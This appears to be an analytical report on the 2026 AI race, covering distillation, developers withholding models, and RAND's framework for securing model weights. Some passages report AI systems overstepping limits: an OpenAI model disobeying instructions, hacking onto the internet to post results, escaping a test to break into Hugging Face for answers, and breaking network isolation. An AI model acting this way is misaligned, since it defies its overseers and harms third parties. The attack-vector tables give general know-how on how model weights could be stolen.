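Distillation reduces the computing power, electricity and basic research that a follower needs. US agencies also argue this, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. But a follower still needs the chips and electricity to train the largest models or to run millions of copies. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of calculations used to train some models show a wide gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs.

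| Model | Country | Release | Training calculations (trillion trillion) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | April 2026 | 9.7 | 150 |

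xAI used about 50 times as many calculations for Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and OpenAI used about seven times as many for GPT-5. The American figures for 2025 are uncertain, and Epoch AI labels both of them speculative. They also describe single training runs, so they cannot show how many chips each country has in total. A company needs far more computing power than one run takes, because it also has to pay for experiments and serve its customers.

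The table offers little evidence that a shortage of chips stops followers from catching up. DeepSeek reached GPT-5's score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the calculations. Better methods could account for some of this reduction. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, matching GPT-5 would have taken about 30 trillion trillion calculations by April 2026. DeepSeek used a third of that. Distillation, faster progress in methods or an error in the estimate for GPT-5 might explain the difference. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, the rate some researchers prefer, matching GPT-5 would have taken about 13 trillion trillion calculations.

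The largest training run did not guarantee first place. A month after Grok 4's release, OpenAI beat it with a model that took about an eighth of the calculations to train. Computing power probably matters more for overtaking the leader than for catching up, because a follower that wants to overtake can no longer copy a better model and has to find out for itself which ideas work. That takes many experiments, some at full scale.

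American officials disagree about how far distillation can take a follower. CISA acting director Nick Andersen warned that it threatens to close the gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the same day that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. Bessent is right that copying alone gives a developer little that the leader lacks, but a follower can add its own training to what it has copied. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and the company claims that Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software. If both claims are true, a model trained partly by distillation has already surpassed its source at one task.

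Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, doubts that the gains from distillation will last, because American companies are getting better at detecting it. A model that has already learned from Claude will keep what it learned, but its successor would need answers from a newer Claude. Better detection would make those answers harder to get, so later generations would take longer to catch up.

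China's government seems to regard computing power as a major American advantage. In its reply to the advisory, the commerce ministry repeatedly accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. American-led restrictions already keep some of the most advanced technology out of China.

A shortage of computing power could hold followers back much more once AI systems do most AI research. All the lags in this record come from years when people did most of that research, and a follower could make up for a shortage of chips with talented staff, published ideas and answers copied from the leader's models. A follower with an equally good automated researcher but a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of it, and would have fewer chips for experiments. If the leader kept its automated researcher for internal use, rivals could not train their own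 models on its answers.

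## Whether developers keep their strongest models to themselves

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that the developer of the first AGI will keep it secret for some months. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few of its teams would know what the system could do. The company would use it to automate research and build stronger systems before telling the public. No current model counts as AGI, but AI companies restricted or cancelled several releases in 2026, which gives an early test of the prediction.

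### Why Kokotajlo expects secrecy

Kokotajlo guessed that leading companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and opponents who might get the project slowed or shut down. Secrecy would also become easier, because AI systems would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know about it.

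Kokotajlo thinks the leaders would still tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. He says he could be wrong about secrecy if training AGI required something hard to conceal, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers.

Kokotajlo wants companies to keep model weights away from terrorists but tell the public what their strongest systems can do. They would publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model their own staff used. He once thought such openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will learn through espionage what is happening.

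One commenter doubted the prediction, saying that the remaining problems on the way to AGI, such as working on longer tasks and making fewer things up, were well known, so outsiders could guess what a company nine months ahead had solved. But guessing that would not tell them how the company had done it. Another doubted the remedy, warning that published scores and model access would show competitors which research to pursue, help them raise money and let them distil the models. A third replied that investors and people in the industry probably know what is happening already, but that without more credible sources the public can dismiss it as hype.

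### Four kinds of withholding

A developer can keep a model's weights secret, limit who may use the model, limit what it will do for them, or hide that it exists. Kokotajlo's prediction is mainly about developers hiding a model's existence.

The leading American developers normally keep their models' weights secret, even for models that anyone can pay to use. Dario Amodei defends the practice, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters of open models want developers to give up that control, so that no single company can decide who uses the models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that tighter scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Secret weights are weak evidence that a company is keeping its strongest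 model to itself, because it needs to keep the weights secret even if it wants to sell the model to everyone.

A company can also offer the same model to different users with different limits. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the public version, refuses risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model. Mythos 5.1 answers more of them, but only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

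### Restricted and cancelled releases in 2026

The table shows what happened to five models that their developers withheld in some way.

| Model | First users outside the company | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations, from 7 April | None, but a public model of the same class followed after nine weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A limited set of organisations, from 3 September | Planned for the following days, without the most advanced hacking abilities |
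| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cyber defenders and early testers, from 30 September | To paying users after 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No general customers | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after the cancellation |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of May 2026 | No general customers | None by late July |

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's statement that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Anthropic hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. Just Security reports that the British government's AI institute independently judged the model's hacking abilities a "step up" from those of other leading models, which supports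 Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for making important software more secure. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists partners including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Google. Sharing its strongest model with Google, a rival, suggests that Anthropic's main aim was not to keep competitors behind. Anthropic watched for misuse but did not block these partners' requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's documents.

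Anthropic disclosed what the model could do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. But Anthropic did not fully control when the model became public. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) says that an accidental leak revealed it on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement.

On 9 June Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department made the company suspend access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks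 OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Both companies wanted to release models more widely than the government would allow, which a developer trying to hoard them would not want.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

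OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September and said paying ChatGPT users would get access over the following days. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions first, and other vetted defenders were to follow. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more hacking requests from everyone else. In tests using requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

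On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was "rolling out soon". Google gave no date for a public release and banned its first partners from sharing or reselling their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google spent the next two weeks on further testing, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. After the wider release, vetted defenders still had a special version for cybersecurity work, and Google planned to give hundreds more partners access to it.

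OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In its safety document of 18 November, the company instead described the decision as a postponement to allow more time to meet its standards, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so the decision delayed customers' access to a new model by a few weeks at most.

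In May, OpenAI publicised the mathematical abilities of a model that it had not released. It did not mention that the model had disobeyed instructions to keep some test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says that OpenAI disclosed this only in July, at least ten weeks after the incident. The company had taken the model down, improved the safeguards and given the model back to its staff.

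In this case, OpenAI announced an ability quickly but took longer to disclose a failure. More results from unreleased models have since become public. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. The OpenAI model may not be the one from May. In either case, the public could see the results but not use the system that produced them.

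### How well the prediction fits

The 2026 releases fit the prediction poorly in one respect, because the developers announced the restricted models and often described them in detail. Their limits on who could use the models also lasted weeks rather than years. Their limits on what the models will do have lasted longer, and public customers still get a more restricted version of Claude than vetted organisations do.

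But a model that a company had kept hidden would not appear in this record. The delays are also counted from each announcement, while Kokotajlo's three to nine months start when the capability first exists inside the company. Without that earlier date, nobody can tell whether a model released 13 days after its announcement was new or had been in use for months.

Recent testimony suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Staff are debating whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes an intermediate option in which customers could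 use the systems only through business, scientific or mathematical applications. Neither company has announced such a policy for its next generation of models.

The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap is. Still, so many people talked to a journalist, which suggests that a company with hundreds of researchers would find it hard to hide a model's existence. Hiding it would be easier if only a few dozen people knew, as Kokotajlo expects for AGI.

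### Commercial pressure to release

OpenAI and Anthropic need customers, especially as both prepare to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says they are trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing quickly and governments that their models are safe. Even the abilities that OpenAI restricts are valuable products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees selling AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue.

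Prices also suggest that developers want their models to be widely used. Unofficial guides list Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They list Fable 5.1, released five months later, at $10 and $50, which is 60% less. Google launched Argon at $2 and $10, according to Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026). Those prices were due to double after 30 November, but would still be less than half of Fable 5.1's.

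Restricting a model can be good for business too. *Release tension* (2026) calls exclusivity a powerful marketing tool and reports that an Asian bank's board summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could join Project Glasswing. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the project's first list.

A developer can also gain influence by choosing its customers, without keeping the model to itself. A security firm with access to the strongest model can find flaws that its competitors miss, so Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which firms have an advantage. OpenAI's programme also began with organisations it had vetted, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports, even though an OpenAI researcher, Fouad Matin, said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

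### Why internal use matters more as AI does more research

A developer that releases models rapidly may still be keeping a stronger one for its own research. This mattered less when people did nearly all the research, because an unreleased model was mainly a product not yet on sale. Now the developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer. Its article *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic employee Nat McAleese said after the release of Fable 5 that he had barely written a line of code since getting the model. Google says that Argon increased the number of code changes AI agents submitted inside the company by more than 35%, and that the number engineers had to undo fell by nearly a third. These are measures of programming rather than research progress, and they come from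 companies with a product to promote.

Even a short period of internal use could become valuable. With the fivefold speed-up from the earlier example, a developer would make about ten months of ordinary progress in nine weeks, the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Today's speed-ups are much smaller, so a developer gains far less from nine weeks of internal use.

Better automated research would also weaken the commercial pressure to release. A developer has a limited number of chips, and those serving customers can't be used for research. If research by AI became valuable enough, the developer might earn more in the long run by keeping its best model for its own research and selling an older one to cover its expenses. Developers still needed customers' money in 2026, so their releases that year may be a poor guide to what a company with AGI would do.

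Staff may also use models with fewer limits than any customer faces, since researchers often test "helpful-only" versions that lack the public ones' safeguards. A dishonest employee could misuse such a version, and even an honest one might not notice if the model spoiled an experiment. An Anthropic spokesperson, asked about the unreleased models, said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

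### What outsiders can learn about internal use

California's SB 53 was the only American state law on advanced AI in force when Transformer reviewed the rules in July 2026. It requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send reports, normally every three months, to the state's emergency services office, where one adviser reviews them. An earlier draft would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it. The law sets no minimum standard for the reports' contents, and the state cannot make a company change its practices on the basis of a report.

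New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use. The act lets the state's financial regulator issue further rules, which could specify what companies must report. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good.

The laws can also miss serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to find the test's answers. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks none of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the incident.

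Outside evaluators can learn more, but only about the models a developer shows them. The British institute's test of Mythos Preview confirmed a claim that the public could not check. Google also took part in the American government's voluntary process for accessing models before release, according to Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026). Testing before release would not reveal models that a company never planned to release. Kokotajlo's proposal would cover every model in internal use, including these, but evaluators would still depend on the company for a complete list.

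Developers' own disclosures cover some of what the laws leave out. On 18 November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). But the company chose what to publish and when, so readers can infer little from its silence about other models.

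### How to tell hoarding from caution

A developer that withholds a model to gain an advantage can publicly say it fears misuse, but what it restricts should help reveal its motive. OpenAI limited Astra's hacking abilities, the danger it had described, and sold access to its other abilities. If a developer warned about hacking but also withheld a system that could do AI research and couldn't hack, caution would be a less convincing explanation.

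A developer that withholds a model out of caution should also limit its own staff's use of it. OpenAI's pause in September limited staff, as did its decision to take down the mathematics model, which an employee said hurt the company's own research. Returning that model to staff but not to the public could reflect either caution or hoarding, because a company can watch its employees more closely than millions of customers. A stronger sign of hoarding would be internal use that kept growing while the company called the same model too dangerous for trusted outsiders.

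The conditions for ending a restriction also matter. Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could release models like Mythos Preview widely, and it announced such a release in June. A company that had working safeguards and still refused to sell access would need another reason for the restriction. The refusal would look worse if the company also kept out independent evaluators, who could test the model on the company's servers without taking a copy.

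The most direct evidence that developers keep their strongest models to themselves would be internal messages showing that executives delayed releasing a model to stop rivals learning from it. Reported complaints from staff mostly suggest the opposite. Some employees at the two companies fear that executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety, which would more likely lead to releasing a dangerous model than to hoarding it.

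## How model weights could be stolen and how protection is graded

A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself gains time only if nobody steals the weights. The usual reference on how weights could be stolen is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. It sorts attackers into five classes and protection into five levels, and AI companies and their critics now use the levels as a common scale.

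The study leaves out the theft of research methods. Nevo and his co-authors focused on weights partly because weights are easier to protect than methods. The file is large, and most people who use a model never need to read the weights.

### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

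The researchers first listed attack vectors, their term for methods that could help someone steal weights. A method qualified if they found evidence that it had worked on a real system. It also qualified if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed, commented on drafts of the scores and discussed them in workshops.

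The final scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than calculated averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND also set aside some opinions, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible when there were known cases of it.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale measures the skill and resources behind a single operation. Operations in each class can do everything that operations in lower classes can.

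| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal group or industrial spies | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

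OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. Insiders have less money and skill than a criminal group, but they already have access to sensitive systems. RAND puts both threats in one class because a company has to invest about the same amount to stop either one.

The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Few states could afford an OC5 operation. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on its entire cyber programme.

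Stealing a model can be much cheaper than building one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while an OC4 operation costs at most $10 million.

### The 38 attack vectors

RAND divides the vectors into nine groups.

| Group | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to take control of the company's computers |
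| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains passwords or other login details, often by deceiving staff |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Finds a poorly protected copy or an unguarded way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits AI software, or imitates the model by studying its answers |
| Access to data or networks | 3 | Intercepts communications, or reaches computers that are kept off outside networks |
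| Physical access | 7 | Enters the building or gets hold of a device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier of equipment, software or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or threatens staff, or gets a spy hired |

Strong protection against one group does little against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe. The weak point may also be outside the office. In a breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, the attackers began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

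The experts' scores run from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. The table shows the ranges for four of the vectors.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
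| Reaching an isolated network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Even an amateur has a fair chance of deceiving an employee. Getting a spy hired takes patience and a convincing false background, so the experts expected criminals to fail at it and leading states to succeed. The number of vectors on the list with a better than 60% chance of success rises from zero for OC1 attackers to two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5.

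RAND says eight attack vectors are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, but its table lists nine, including getting a spy hired and staging an armed break-in. A company that prepared only for criminals might not consider any of them.

### What each security level adds

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop, so SL1 corresponds to OC1 and SL5 to OC5. Each level also requires all the protections of the levels below it.

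SL1 consists of measures that many ordinary businesses already take. Staff need more than a password to log in, the company updates its software fairly often, and people can open only the data they need for their work.

At SL2, the company applies good security practice everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, monitors the copies on its network, records every sensitive use and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

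SL3 adds protection against insiders and against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. RAND tells companies to assume that attackers will have unexpected access or abilities. A company therefore needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by intelligence agencies. At this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware with the most critical tasks, so the company has to build the main restrictions into specialised hardware. It also isolates the stored weights and uses confidential computing, which uses the chips to shield the weights from the rest of the system even while the model runs. The company needs four independent layers of security, has to vet its investors, and must prioritise preventing leaks over its other goals. These measures reduce productivity and convenience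 much more than those of SL3.

SL5 would require eight independent layers of security, and the weights would have to be completely isolated except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could meet this standard yet.

The SL4 measures include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it would take about 93 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice the theft.

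But the system also has to send answers to customers. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each. Sending them takes 32 megabits per second, enough to carry out the whole file in about three days. If the company spread the work over 1,000 groups of chips and limited each group's output separately, a thief who controlled one group would need about eight years, but one who controlled them all could take a different part of the file from each and still finish in about three days.

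The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The example suggests that the answer depends on the system. A system that only stores weights needs to send out almost nothing, so a strict limit would hardly disrupt it, but a busy service needs a much looser one.

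Experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed somewhat about the details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Why the scores are not theft rates

RAND's percentages are expert estimates for an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, not for Anthropic or Google. The experts also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A theft that needed three steps, each with a 70% chance, would succeed only about 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

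But a state can try more than once. If each attempt had a 34% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a defence that stopped the first would probably stop some of the others.

RAND also gives an attack a low score if the attacker could carry it out but would probably find it too costly or risky. A government that believed a rival's AGI would be decisive might accept much greater risks, so the 2024 scores may be too low for the first AGI.

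The security levels are also based on judgement. RAND generally assigned each measure to the lowest level at which attackers could use the method it blocks, then revised the lists with the experts. It did not measure whether companies with SL3 protections lose fewer secrets than companies with SL2 protections. A criminal group could therefore still steal the weights of a company that had completed every item on the SL3 list.

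RAND had a good reason to rely on judgement, because the best attackers often go undetected and a study of known break-ins would underestimate them. But when experts disagree about such attackers, there is little public evidence to resolve the disagreement. The experts' views on OC4 and OC5 varied much more than those on the lower classes.

AI has also made attackers more capable since 2024. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux operating system. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic developed its Mythos models, argues that the latest systems may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. A criminal group with such a system might carry out operations that RAND's experts expected only from an intelligence agency.

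RAND's classes also cover only human attackers. Thiergart wants companies to treat AI systems as possible insider threats. An OpenAI model broke through its network isolation in September 2026, which supports her view, although OpenAI did not report that the model had copied its own weights.

### The SL3 standard of August 2026

In 2024, RAND described the new requirements of SL3 in about 40 entries, many only a few words long. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) replaces them with a standard of 262 controls. RAND adapted these from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, which should make the standard easier to adopt and check.

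The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 table, OC3 attackers had a better than 20% chance of succeeding with 29 of the 38 vectors, so RAND must have changed the list, the scores or the cut-off since then.

RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A typical model has kept first place on Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so a company that started on SL3 after building the best model would probably lose its lead before it finished.

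RAND's 2024 study explains several of the protections that SL3 requires.

A company should keep few copies of the weights. Researchers can easily leave extra copies behind when they test a model or move it between systems, and a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND's experts gave OC4 attackers a better than 80% chance of exploiting such a copy at an average company. Keeping all the weights on a few monitored systems also makes other protections possible, because the company then knows where every copy is. Thiergart said in 2025 that some companies still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

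Few people should be able to read the weights directly. Researchers can test or retrain a model through a restricted program that returns only the results. Sensitive actions can require approval from more than one person, so a thief would have to corrupt or deceive several employees. Some of RAND's experts thought at most a few dozen people should have access, while others found such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would make a strict limit more workable, because researchers could keep working without being able to copy the weights.

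An insider-threat programme looks for signs that an employee, or someone using an employee's account, is misusing access. Software can flag unusual activity, such as a large transfer by someone who normally only runs tests, for security staff to investigate. SL3 also requires training, a way for staff to report risks, and decoys that attract intruders and reveal their presence. Monitoring is less likely to catch a thief whose normal job involves the weights. Klaus Fuchs, for example, betrayed the design of the atomic bomb using the access his job gave him.

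### What the developers say about their security

Anthropic has published the most detailed plans, but they explain its goals better than they provide evidence that outsiders can check. Its scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL) is separate from RAND's. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop most attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still applies ASL-3 protections across its models and now requires security against insider threats.

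Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry but does not promise to reach it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company could otherwise fall behind. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

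Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including the prevention of theft and sabotage. It does not claim that its present security is sufficient for future models. The company publishes risk reports with a section on weight security, but its policy allows it to redact them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help a thief.

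Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale and recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. SL4 is for models that could do AI research largely without human involvement. These recommendations are for future models, so they do not show what level Google has reached.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that threshold for self-improvement, so the requirement already applies. But even if OpenAI meets its own standard, outsiders cannot tell from that where the company stands on RAND's scale.

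METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures for protecting weights in 11 of the company policies it compared. But a policy can commit a company to a level of protection that nobody outside the company has tested.

### What outsiders estimate

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others were much further behind. She has unusually good contacts because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. But the estimate was informal and her own, and she did not say which company was at which level.

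*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers' security at roughly SL3, modestly better than Thiergart's estimate, but warns that this is not enough against attackers with more resources than criminals and insiders. If both estimates are right, developers have improved but remain exposed to the states most likely to want their models.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, was blunter at a congressional hearing. According to a summary by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he said that the United States could not protect its weights from a determined attempt by China's ruling party to steal them. His statement is consistent with the other two, but none of the three includes test results. If an independent team tried to steal the weights with the company's permission, the result would be much better evidence.

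### Known thefts and the questions from Congress

RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model whose performance was close to GPT-4's. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so neither case shows how hard it is to break into a developer's own systems.

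Other known thefts involved research and designs. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Such documents can help a rival build better hardware, but they do not contain a finished model.

In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), they asked whether the companies could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models and had policies for reporting security threats to the government. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. They wanted answers by 20 May.

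The number of Chinese nationals an AI company employs would be a poor measure of the danger of theft. Any employee can take a bribe or give in to threats, and the number doesn't show what the company lets each person copy. Thiergart also warns that AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers whom they could not easily replace.

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. Reuters' Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that the companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and that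 few thefts of weights by malicious actors are known.

Stealing today's models would not be enough for China to erase the American lead in AI, because it would still need enough chips and American companies would keep improving their models. Khanna's warning that China could erase that lead with a single click is closer to the truth if what it steals is an automated AI researcher.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. RAND reports that intrusions by the most capable attackers usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that found a theft might also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

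Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear of such a theft only 10% of the time. If no theft has been reported, that person should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If the public would hear 80% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against theft by criminals, who might try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, than against theft by intelligence services, which would want to use them secretly.

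The distillation campaigns are a better reason to doubt that Chinese companies already have the leading American models. A company with the weights of Claude Fable 5 would have little need to collect the model's answers through disguised accounts. But the Chinese government could have stolen the weights and kept them from its companies, since a sudden improvement in their models might reveal the theft.

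## What it would take to keep a leading state out

In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet protect its weights from a leading state's top-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make that level of protection possible. In March 2026 it set out its first draft, version 0.1, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Contributors included senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse every measure.

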